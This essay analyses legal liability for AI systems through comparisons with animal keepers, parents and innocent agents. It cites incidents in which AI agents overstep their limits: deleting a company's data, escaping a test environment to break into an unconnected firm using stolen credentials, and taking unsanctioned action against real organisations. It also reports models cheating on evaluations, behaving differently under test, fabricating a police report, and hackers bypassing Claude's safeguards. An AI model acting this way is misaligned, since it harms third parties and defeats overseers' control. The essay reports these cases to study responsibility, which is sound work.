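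The case against holding a self-driving car's owner liable as its keeper is that the owner has no control over how safely it drives. A man who knows that his dog snaps at cyclists can muzzle it, but he cannot fix a car that brakes late. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, a speaker calls it "the worst possible outcome" if owners become liable for whatever happens after they press the button for autonomous driving. Liability could still lead an owner to insure the car and use it less, but it would put the pressure on the wrong party unless his insurer could recover the money from the manufacturer.

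English law allows an animal to have more than one keeper, so a victim could sue whichever keeper was easiest to reach. But a keeper has to own or possess the animal, and ownership and possession are hard to apply to software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers arguably keeps possession of it. If it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it gives up possession of the downloaded copies, like a breeder who has sold a litter. Two equally dangerous models could therefore have different keepers merely because their developers distribute them differently.

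French courts have dealt with divided control over ordinary objects. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, France's highest civil court held that the carrier was not necessarily answerable for a danger inside the cylinders. French lawyers went on to distinguish control of a thing's structure, which may stay with the manufacturer, from control of its behaviour, which passes to the person using it. Applied to AI, this would make the developer answerable for a fault in the model and the user answerable for a reckless instruction. But the distinction can fail with a learning system, because its behaviour comes from its internal structure and its instructions together. The agent at PocketOS guessed when it should have checked, which is arguably a structural fault, but the guess was disastrous only because other people had left permissions open.

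Looking at how the parties were using the system may therefore work better than searching for one permanent keeper. *Acting with AI* distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. When someone uses the system purely as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies. When a person and the system plan together, the paper adapts the control test courts use to identify independent contractors. Autonomous drift is closest to the case of the bolting horse, and the keeper's identity matters most there.

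Another approach gives each party its own duties. Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* (2020) proposes preset levels of care for designers, operators and end users, which might include monitoring a robot, building in an emergency brake, and continuing to support and patch it. A party that neglected its duty would be liable, while one that met it would face only the existing rules. This is less simple than having one keeper, but it matches each party's duties to what that party can do.

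### Animals are born and AI is made

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that robots are not like animals in the ways that matter for liability. They agree that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability, but think that strict liability and negligence are relevant because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability". Animal owners influence a natural creature by training it, whereas manufacturers create the robot. They add that people completely understand a robot's circuits, that human coders wrote its instructions, and that even a learning machine depends on its designers and trainers.

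John Danaher replies in Philosophical Disquisitions that the line between natural and artificial is less clear than this. Breeders have shaped domesticated animals for many generations, and robot builders also start with materials and techniques inherited from others. He also doubts that anyone completely understands a robot, since large teams assemble it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. He is right about this, and the point is stronger for a modern language model, whose developers can know every circuit in the computer and still be unable to predict an answer.

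Danaher's other argument about knowledge is weaker. He notes that scientists have mapped the genome and neural circuits of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and that this does not make anyone responsible for what the worm does. But nobody designed the worm or sold it to the public, and knowledge may matter much more when the party that has it also made the product and put it on the market.

Danaher recalls that the neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it in mid-charge by radio. Owners could in principle control dangerous animals this way, but the law does not require it, probably because people would think it cruel. How much control the law can demand therefore depends partly on the moral status of the thing controlled. If a robot cannot suffer, its maker cannot cite cruelty as a reason for leaving out an emergency brake.

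Johnson and Verdicchio hold that robots do not and will not suffer, so they see no obstacle here. Danaher thinks they assert this more than they argue for it. In his view, behaviour is the best evidence of whether anything can feel, and a robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal should have moral status. This test is hard to apply to systems trained on human writing, because they can produce descriptions of pain whether or not they feel any. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about cruelty, but it hardly justifies letting a dangerous machine run without an off switch.

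The product model also has problems. Lior explains that an American claimant usually has to prove a manufacturing defect, a design defect or an inadequate warning. Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because copying it introduces few errors. To prove a design defect, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. A company can fairly cheaply meet its duty to warn by listing many possible dangers. A keeper's strict liability would spare victims these problems, so rejecting the comparison with animals would disadvantage them.

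Lior also objects to the comparison because people create AI for a human purpose, while animals have their own needs and desires, which make them unpredictable. She overstates the contrast when she says that animals come into being without human interference, since breeders choose which guide dogs will mate. Still, a guide dog may chase a squirrel for reasons unconnected with guiding. When an AI agent does something nobody wanted, the cause is usually how people trained it or the goal they gave it.

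Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, uses a similar contrast to argue that a guide dog can bear some moral responsibility but a machine cannot. She is responding to the philosopher John Sullins, who suggested that credit for a guide dog's work belongs to a network that includes the breeder, the trainer, the user and perhaps the dog. Balogh's reason is that the dog's nature precedes human intervention, whereas people engineered the machine's. She argues that even a machine that learns does so within limits its designers set. However, people have shaped a wild tiger's nature even less than a guide dog's, and that does not make the tiger more responsible for mauling someone.

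The case for holding people liable is stronger for AI than for animals because people make AI. The Henleys had to pay for the harm their panicked horses caused, even though they had not given the horses the instinct to bolt. A company that trained a system to pursue goals persistently has a weaker excuse when the system pursues one too far. Lior's objection is therefore a good reason to change who pays, but it does little to justify abandoning strict liability.

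Animals have no manufacturers, so animal law has few rules about manufacturers' liability. The nearest equivalent is the breeder, who is rarely liable when a dog bites someone years after the sale, unless perhaps the breeder concealed a known danger. American courts even disagree about whether a living animal can be a defective product. AI developers, by contrast, are obvious defendants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, described by the law firm Jones Walker, a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed several claims to proceed based on allegations that included the product's design, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A rule copied directly from dog law would overlook the developer and focus on whoever was controlling the AI at the time. But a developer that runs its own chatbot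 can change it overnight for every user, while a breeder has no control over a puppy after selling it.

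## Do the rules for children and incapacitated adults fit AI?

Most people who compare AI to children want to borrow the parents' duty to supervise. Courts could also borrow the standard of care and ask whether the machine itself behaved reasonably, or make the machine pay, as a German court can make a wealthy child pay. Animal law has no equivalent of these last two rules, because nobody can sue an animal.

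### The company as parent

Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, consider treating the people behind an AI system as its parents. As Lior describes this comparison, an owner, operator, designer, trainer or programmer would have to take reasonable care to control the system. They would be liable only if they knew it tended to cause a particular kind of damage and did nothing about it. For example, a clinic that knows its scheduling agent sometimes cancels the wrong patient's appointment would have to restrict the agent or check its work. If the agent emailed a patient's records to a stranger for the first time, the clinic would probably not be liable under this rule.

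Lior calls this rule fundamentally identical to the one for domesticated animals, but it is more lenient. The keeper of a bull he knows to be dangerous is liable however good his fence was, while a mother who locks her son's air rifle in a sturdy cabinet is not liable if he breaks in and takes it.

The rule for parents also varies widely between countries, so comparing an AI company to a parent does little to determine its liability until someone chooses which country's rule to apply. The American rule would require the victim to prove careless supervision. The German rule would require the company to prove that it supervised adequately, which makes more sense for AI because the company usually has the records. The French rule would make the company pay even if it was not at fault.

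Still, parents' duties continue over time, which is a useful model for AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an American cyberbullying case that established a continuing duty to supervise once parents have notice of a child's harmful conduct online. Hilbert thinks companies have a similar duty to monitor their systems after release and respond to problems. Under such a rule, the operator of MJ Rathbun would probably be at fault for leaving the agent running after it attacked a Matplotlib volunteer.

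Lior's first objection is that an AI system has no clear parent, whereas it is usually obvious who is responsible for a child. Hilbert answers that "it takes a village to raise an AI". In his comparison, a developer decides what a system should optimise, much as parents make basic choices about language and values, and training corresponds to upbringing and schooling. A deployer's restrictions are like school rules, and a user's prompts are like instructions from a teacher or coach. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would be the parent, the makers of Cursor something like the school, and PocketOS the coach.

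The village comparison describes well who influenced the system, but tort law does not hold a village liable for what a child does. A football coach who tells a boy to foul an opponent is liable for that instruction, and the boy's parents are liable for their own carelessness, if any. The comparison therefore supports giving each party duties that match what it can do, as Rachum-Twaig proposed for robots. It is also harder to identify who controls an AI system than who controls a child. Parents can usually overrule a coach, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't stop a stranger from running a copy.

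### Upbringing and retraining

Lior's other objection concerns the purpose of parental duties. Children are expected to grow into responsible adults, and the law is meant to encourage parents to help them do so, so it treats a child's mischief partly as a matter of education. People make AI systems to carry out tasks and do not expect them to join adult society.

This is a good reason not to copy the parts of the law that protect a child's development, but a weaker reason to reject a duty to supervise, because the law also imposes that duty where nobody expects improvement. German law imposes it on people responsible for supervising an incapacitated adult, and an American hospital that takes charge of a patient it knows to be dangerous must take reasonable care to control him. If the patient has advanced dementia, the purpose is to keep people safe. A company supervising an AI system is in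 a similar position to the hospital, although the company also built the system and profits from deploying it.

Before the technology existed, Alan Turing, whom Hilbert quotes, wrote of building a "child-machine" and teaching it. Developers now do something similar when they train a language model on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Like parents, developers cannot give a rule for every situation, and they may teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to please its users may learn to flatter them, much as a girl whose parents praise only her marks may learn to cheat.

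Developers have much more power over a model than parents have over a child. They choose the model's goal and the material it learns from, and they can restore an earlier version if training goes badly. They can also test thousands of copies in dangerous situations before releasing any. Parents can't test a child this way, so developers have less excuse for a bad result.

Common-law courts mostly look at how parents handled a particular danger, and rarely at how well they brought up the child. Italian courts consider both. If courts applied the common-law rule to AI, they might focus on what a company did after release and overlook careless training, which may be the company's worst mistake.

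Parents stop being responsible for a child who grows up, partly because an adult can refuse their orders, earn money and be sued. Some people think a maker's responsibility for an AI system could end in a similar way, and Scherer suggests that if the law treated AI systems like children, it could give them more rights as they "mature". But becoming more capable does not by itself let a model refuse its developer's orders, earn money or be sued. The developer may still be able to retrain it or shut it down, and may still keep the income from it.

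Hilbert thinks makers remain responsible unless a system can replace its goals with new ones that nobody can trace to human input, which he says no existing system can do. This test is doubtful, because an adult may have got all her values from her mother and still be responsible for what she does. A company that released a system able to discard every goal it was given would also have taken an enormous risk, which is a reason to hold the company liable.

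Transferring responsibility to the machine could also leave victims worse off. A German teenager held liable in place of a careless parent can at least earn money later to pay the damages. If the law shifted liability from a developer to an AI it considered mature, the victim could not collect damages, because the AI owns nothing.

### A standard of care for machines

A court could judge an AI system by the care expected of similar systems, much as the Utah Supreme Court compared a nine-year-old skier with other nine-year-olds. But AI systems have no equivalent of age. A model released last month may be worse at a task than one released two years ago, and training a model for longer does not make it better at everything. The standard could also be circular, because a few companies largely determine how careful AI agents are, while parents have no such joint control over how careful nine-year-olds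 are. If most coding agents sometimes delete databases, a company could argue that its agent was no more careless than its peers.

The reasons for being lenient with children are also weaker for AI. Everyone who suffers from the child standard once benefited from it as a child, but nobody has been an AI system. Shulman's argument that children need room to learn applies better, because developers also learn from releasing imperfect systems. Hilbert quotes a remark that the whole planet tests a released model "for you for free", and objects that the testing isn't free for the people the model harms. Unlike a child learning to cycle, who can't avoid wobbling near other people, a company can do much of its testing in private, and if it has to learn in public it can compensate those it hurts.

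The main alternative is to compare the machine with a competent human. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott imagines a crane whose operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. The victim would have to prove negligence if the operator was human, but the claim would fall under strict product liability if the operator was a computer. Abbott thinks this difference discourages companies from automating even when automation would save lives.

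Abbott illustrates the drawback with two cars that each travel ten billion miles. A human drives one and causes a death every 100 million miles, while a computer drives the other and causes one every billion. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, but replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind would reduce it to 20. He argues that, past a certain point, it is worth accepting a weaker incentive to improve the machines to get more people to use them.

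He would therefore apply negligence once a manufacturer proves that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would then ask whether the computer's act was careless, regardless of how well it was designed. A diagnostic program that outperforms doctors overall would still be negligent if it missed a lung cancer that a doctor should have found. If a company predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars caused one every 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

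Abbott presents this as the more lenient rule for manufacturers, but it may help some victims. They could find it much easier to show that a competent crane operator would not have dropped the frame there than to prove that the software's design was defective. Vicarious liability also needs a wrongful act for someone else to answer for, and Abbott's standard supplies one when a machine causes the harm. Computers own nothing, so he would have the manufacturer and other companies in the supply chain pay.

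Negligence still leaves some victims without compensation. If a driverless car hits a cyclist in a situation where a careful human would have done the same, the cyclist bears the loss. That may be worth accepting to get dangerous human drivers off the road, but Abbott's totals count only deaths and don't show who bears the losses.

Abbott's rule covers computers doing work that a person could reasonably do, so it resembles the adult-activity exception, under which a fourteen-year-old driver gets no allowance for age. In the third Restatement that exception covers only dangerous activities, so an AI system that drives or operates a crane would lose any allowance, while one that keeps accounts might not. Limiting the exception this way would be odd for AI. Other drivers cannot see that a driver is fourteen, and a customer emailing an AI bookkeeper may not know that it is not a person. The company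 offering the bookkeeper also chose to offer it for adult work, which is a better reason for refusing an allowance than anything a fourteen-year-old does.

The treatment of mentally incapacitated adults also supports holding AI systems to the ordinary standard. English and American courts hold these adults to that standard partly because judges do not want to measure an individual's incapacity. Measuring an AI system's incapacity would be at least as hard, and its maker would have an interest in exaggerating it.

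The human standard may be too low in some respects. A computer can watch in every direction and brake sooner than any person, so a crash that no human could have avoided may still be the result of bad driving by a machine. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that takes account of such differences. But machines also have unusual weaknesses. If courts excused a car for failing to recognise a pedestrian in fancy dress because cars are bad at that, they would be bringing back the allowance made for children. A fairer rule would require at least ordinary human competence and expect the machine to use any superior abilities it has, much as courts expect a surgeon to use her extra skill.

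Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes from agency law the idea that agents built for a particular field should also meet a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in it. A medical agent, for example, would have to be more careful about drug doses than a general assistant answering the same question. But this might lead well-resourced companies to avoid making specialised agents, leaving the work to companies that make less reliable ones. A patient harmed by the general assistant might also wonder why its maker should face a lower standard because it hadn't specialised.

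Ramakrishnan uses the human comparison differently in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial or emotional harm. He would extend the duty of care to cases where a model causes such harm by behaving much like a person committing a serious wrong. The extended duty might cover a case where an AI agent tricks a pensioner out of her savings. A court could then compare the agent's conduct with a fraudster's without deciding whether the agent is as guilty.

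### Making the machine pay

Courts can hold a child or a deluded adult personally liable, and the claimant can collect if that person has property or, like the uncle in *Dunnage v Randall*, insurance. An AI system has neither, so before a claimant could collect from it, someone would have to give it money and the legal capacity to own that money.

The oldest model for this is the Roman *peculium*, a fund or other property that a master allowed a slave to manage. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that if a slave made a deal on the master's direct orders, the master was liable in full. If the deal belonged to the slave's ordinary management of the fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. Lior reports that Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, would adapt this to robots, so that people who deal with them have some security and owners do not face ruinous claims.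 (Roman slaves were people whom the law wrongly treated as property, so the comparison can only concern how the fund worked.)

The *peculium* was designed for trade and works much less well for accidents. A merchant could ask how large a slave's fund was before lending to him, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to check its account first. If the account holds $50,000 and her injuries cost $2 million, limiting the owner's liability to that account would leave her with most of the loss. The Romans dealt with a slave's wrongs under a separate rule, noxal surrender. Lior notes that Pagallo makes no clear proposal for liability outside contracts. She also thinks the *peculium* adds nothing to the modern law of agency, under which a company can already act through an agent that has no money of its own.

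Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, prefer a model from maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This doesn't require anyone to think the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving some AI agents a similar limited personality, so that a court could seize their operating capital or "arrest" their software. They have in mind an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

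The obvious objection is that software is easy to copy. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it. If a court froze one copy of a trading agent, whoever controlled it could start another under a new name the same day. An agent with access to other computers might be able to start the copy itself, without an owner's help. Leibo and colleagues propose giving each agent a stable identity, through registration or a cryptographic address, but an operator who wanted to escape a judgment could leave the new copy unregistered.

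Seizing an agent's money is more promising because nobody can copy a bank balance. But an operator could empty the account every evening, so the law would need to require a minimum balance or insurance, and banks would have to refuse agents without it. The person who launched the agent would then be paying for the insurance, and making the agent the insured party would add little, except when the agent has no living or identifiable owner. In that case, seizing its capital could compensate a victim and might also stop the agent by leaving it unable to pay for its servers.

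A fund can cover a whole industry instead of a particular machine. Hilbert describes two existing examples: an American tax on every dose of vaccine that pays for vaccine injuries, and a common fund to which all nuclear operators must contribute. About 60 per cent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on AI companies could compensate injured people even when nobody can establish who was at fault, and a company could not avoid the levy by replacing one AI model with another. But if every company paid the same rate, a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. Hilbert therefore wants such funds to supplement liability for fault rather than replace it.

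### The innocent agent

Criminal law also has a rule for people who use children or animals to commit crimes. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the user counts as the offender when whoever carries out the criminal act lacks the necessary guilt. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* gives the example of a person who induces a young child to carry out the act. The innocent agent may also be an ordinary adult who does not know what is going on. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. She was innocent because she did not know about the poison, and Saunders was guilty of murder although he had not given the child the apple.

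*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three models, the first of which is "perpetration-via-another". *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) explains that in this model the AI program takes the place of the child, the mentally incapacitated person or the dog ordered to attack, and the programmer or user who directed it is the offender. Tort law reaches a similar result. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour has committed a battery himself, so the neighbour can sue him without relying on the special rules for animal keepers.

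The doctrine works well when someone misuses AI deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had got around Claude's safeguards and used it to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers intended the break-ins, so they are guilty even though Claude did most of the work. No one has to decide whether Claude could be blamed, because if it could, the hackers would still be guilty as its accomplices.

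Innocent agency does not work when nobody intended the harm. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and discovers weeks later that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired humans running the meetings. The user did not want a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired workers may not have known what they were part of. Saunders was guilty because he planned a murder, but no person planned the pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that perhaps no one would be criminally liable under present law. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, which would close the gap but punish some people who are not to blame.

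Hallevy's second model is meant to cover more cases by holding a programmer or user liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. But Kingston points out that American courts normally use this rule against accomplices who knew that some criminal scheme was under way. A bank robber's driver may be liable when the robber shoots a guard because the driver had already joined a crime, whereas the user in Krook's example had only asked for money.

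Mukherjee and Chang also draw on innocent agency, but for unintended harm they treat the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. They look at what goals it pursued, what risks its developers could have predicted, and what safeguards those developers built in. One of their examples is software that scored rental applicants. A lawsuit alleged that it gave too much weight to credit history and ignored the guaranteed income from housing vouchers. One can ask why the company left that income out, or why landlords relied on the scores, without proving that the company wanted to exclude voucher holders. This can reveal carelessness, which is a much less serious charge than using an innocent agent to commit a crime.

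An incident that Hilbert describes falls between deliberate misuse and pure accident. An operator switched off a cybersecurity agent's safety filters to measure what it could do. Over four and a half days and about 17,600 actions, the agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unconnected company, all to get a higher score. Hilbert appeals to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. But the operator chose only the end and the agent found the means, so Anscombe's principle does not make the operator a burglar who used an innocent agent. Whether the operator was negligent in deliberately removing the safeguards depends on how likely a break-out should have seemed.

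## What changes when developers do not know what their system can do?

Whether it was careless to switch off a cybersecurity agent's safety filters depends on how dangerous the agent should have seemed. Courts ask similar questions about dogs and children, but people have lived with both for thousands of years and have no comparable experience with an AI model that finished training last month.

### What the older rules take for granted

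The rules on animals assume that people know how the species behaves. The judge in the circus elephant case could rely on what everyone knows about elephants, and Mrs Henley knew that frightened horses bolt. The rules on children assume that people know how children usually develop, which is why American judges can exempt children under five as a group. Both sets of rules also assume that a keeper or parent can watch the individual and will often notice a bad temper or a habit of throwing stones before anyone gets badly hurt.

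A new AI model has no species in this sense. The closest comparison is usually the company's previous model, which can be a poor guide to what the new one can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of three OpenAI models on AISI's hardest simulated company network. The network's design had undergone a security review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed.

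Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that the simulation had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not mean that a customer using the public version could break into a real company, but the test did reveal an ability that the earlier model had not shown.

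A model's development is also less orderly than a child's. A toddler who can climb onto a chair will soon be able to reach the kettle, and her parents know to move it. A model can acquire an ability as a side effect of training for something else. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes from general improvements in autonomy and programming, rather than from training in hacking. A developer that only wanted to improve a model's programming may therefore also make it better at hacking.

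Researchers disagree about how suddenly such abilities appear. Pearson's *Whodunit?* recounts a Google executive's claim in 2023 that the company's chatbot, Bard, had learned Bengali after a few prompts, without training dedicated to the language. Stanford researcher Rylan Schaeffer argued that many apparent jumps come from the way people measure abilities. If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, steady progress looks like a sudden leap. This matters for liability because a developer that could have foreseen an ability with a better test has a weaker excuse for being surprised by it.

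A model's abilities also do not come in the combinations people expect. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful, although the same research found rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers. The PocketOS case suggests that nobody should assume an AI agent able to rebuild a database knows better than to delete one on a guess, as an employer usually can with an engineer.

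### What testing misses

A developer can watch its model by testing it, as a keeper watches a dog, but a test may not settle what the model can do. While OpenAI was still assessing Astra, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. One way to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company that built the model could not yet say whether it was able to do this. (OpenAI later gave both Astra models the Critical rating.)

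A model's score depends on how much computing power the testers let it use. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve. A failed attempt may therefore show only that the model failed with that much computing power. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Models also outgrow the tests used to measure them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models can now complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They add that these abilities are getting harder to measure, partly because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people need to finish it. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours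 of skilled work.

Even specialists in testing for dangerous abilities can lose control of an agent. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software or suppliers the target relies on.

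### The kind of harm and the exact route

Suppose one of those organisations had suffered a loss and sued. AISI might have replied that nobody expected the model to attack that target in that way. This would probably have been a weak defence. A negligence claimant normally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and people who test a model's ability to hack can foresee that it might hack something.

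In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses this rule to argue that legal scholars have overstated the problem of unpredictability. They often assume that new technology needs new law and credit existing systems with a degree of independence that only a much more general AI would have. In his view, existing systems do particular jobs, and the harm each might do is easy to identify. A diagnostic program may miss a tumour, and a self-driving car may hit someone. A hospital that relies on the program knowingly takes a risk, and courts have long been able to judge whether a risk was reasonable.

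In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, Rachum-Twaig accepts this for simple cases. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the injuries are foreseeable even if nobody can explain why it did so. But he thinks a sufficiently capable machine could cause almost any type of harm. One of his examples is a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks her in. Courts would then struggle to define the kind of harm that must be foreseeable. A narrow definition would make much of the harm these machines cause unforeseeable, while one as broad as "harm caused by AI" would make all of it foreseeable, and the requirement would no longer protect anyone from liability.

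Herbosch's premise has dated quickly, since one general-purpose model can now do many different jobs, including breaking into networks. He concedes that his argument may weaken as agents become more autonomous. His conclusion still holds for most accidents because what people can foresee depends on the job and access they give the model as well as on its capabilities. Someone who lets a coding agent near live systems can foresee that it might destroy data. At PocketOS, the loss of data was foreseeable even though nobody foresaw that the agent would find that key in that file.

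A harder case is the Anthropic model that sent the police an invented tip about a murder. Developers know that language models make things up, but whether that makes a false police report a foreseeable kind of harm depends on how broadly a court describes the harm.

In a negligence claim, even if the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, the court must still decide whether they should have taken more care. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

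Opacity makes the probability of harm, P, hard to estimate. Suppose an agent might cause a loss of $2 million, and its developer does not know whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $20,000 at the higher probability and $200 at the lower. A precaution that costs $5,000 is worth taking only at the higher probability, so Rachum-Twaig has good reason to think courts will struggle to set the standard of care. But a precaution that costs $50 is worth taking either way. Requiring confirmation before a program deletes a company's storage probably costs about that little, and a court could find a developer careless for omitting it without knowing much about the model.

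### The reward for not looking

A developer's ignorance is a bigger problem when liability depends on what the defendant actually knew, as it does under the English version of the scienter rule. A dog's owner can hardly avoid learning how the dog behaves, but a developer learns about its model mainly by paying for tests. Suppose two companies release coding agents that each delete the wrong files once in every thousand jobs. One company ran ten thousand test jobs, saw about ten such deletions and released the agent anyway, while the other ran no tests. If a court applied the scienter rule, only the company that ran the tests would be strictly liable the next time its agent deleted the wrong files.

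The incentive not to test is limited, because untested products tend to be bad and someone injured by one could still try to prove negligence. But a company has more commercial reason to look for faults that annoy its customers than for faults that injure strangers, who need tort law most.

This kind of ignorance is also a poor moral excuse. Lima and Cha make knowledge a condition of blame, but it matters why someone lacks it. A developer that decides not to run an obvious safety test has made a choice, much like the drunk in German law or Erma Veith, who drove despite some warning of her illness. It is harder to blame a developer that ran every reasonable test and found nothing.

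Companies will often know only partly what their systems can do. A man who says he cannot rule out that his dog bites has admitted a good reason to muzzle it until he finds out, but not that it bites. OpenAI's statement about Astra was similar. If courts treated every such statement as proof that the company knew of a dangerous propensity, companies would stop making them, and the public would learn less.

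Outsiders may also find it hard to show what a developer knew. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. A court can order a company to give a claimant documents that a researcher is not allowed to publish, but the claimant has to sue first and know roughly what to ask for.

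### No normal model

In American law the keeper of a domesticated animal is strictly liable only for a propensity that is abnormal for its category, so a court that applied this rule to AI would need some idea of what is normal for a model. Models released within a few months of each other can differ widely. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was certainly unusual when AISI tested it, but it soon stopped being unusual.

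What is normal for an AI system can change within months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models beat the projections. A claim can take years to reach trial, and by then a tendency that was rare at the time of the accident might be standard. The court would have to reconstruct what was normal in the month of the accident.

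A dangerous tendency can also be normal from the start. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If most models cheat, the American rule would excuse their developers, just as it would probably have excused the Henleys because bolting is normal for horses. The House of Lords' reading of the Animals Act would help victims more, because it covers behaviour that is normal only in particular circumstances. Excusing what is normal makes some sense for horses, because people have accepted their ordinary risks for centuries, but with AI it would be circular, just as it would be to judge a system's care by that of its peers.

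### Copies and updates

When copies of a model share the same weights, one copy's failure is evidence about all of them, whereas a dog's bite is evidence only about that dog. If the law treated every copy as a separate dog, each could do some damage before its keeper became strictly liable, and with a popular model that might happen a million times. It would be better to treat identical copies as one animal, so that a wrongful deletion by a copy in Ohio counts as notice about a copy in Osaka.

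A fault in one copy is a less reliable guide to the others once the copies have come to differ. Rachum-Twaig warns that if robots keep learning after they are sold, a fault in one may not predict how another will behave, because each has had different data and interacted with different people. Copies can also differ in their permissions. If one agent deletes a database, the developer learns little about a copy that has no access to one.

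Running many copies of a system also means that the people who know about a fault can be different from the people it affects. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in a million jobs will make about ten a day if it does ten million jobs daily. Its developer will hear about them if it collects reports, but a dentist who uses the agent to manage her appointments may never see one. A rule based on knowledge would therefore apply to the developer and not the dentist, which seems fair. But a developer that publishes its model's weights for others to run may receive no reports.

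Pearson would give end users like the dentist a "negligence shield", which would protect them from liability for using AI carelessly, but not for using it recklessly or with intent to do harm. He begins with Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and told the court in 2023 that he "just never could imagine that ChatGPT would fabricate cases". A lawyer would find it much harder to say that today, because a well-publicised fault puts users on notice as well as developers. A general shield could also protect a user who leaves a powerful key where an agent can find it, even though avoiding that mistake requires no understanding of neural networks.

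Updates make what developers know about earlier versions less useful. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer version also succeeded three times in ten on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a larger change between two OpenAI models. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones.

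If the law treated each version as a new animal, a developer could release an update and no longer count as knowing about a fault. Courts could prevent this by presuming that a known tendency survives an update until the developer shows that it is gone. The presumption would place little burden on a careful developer, because a keeper is strictly liable only for harm that results from the known tendency, and a tendency that no longer exists cannot cause harm.

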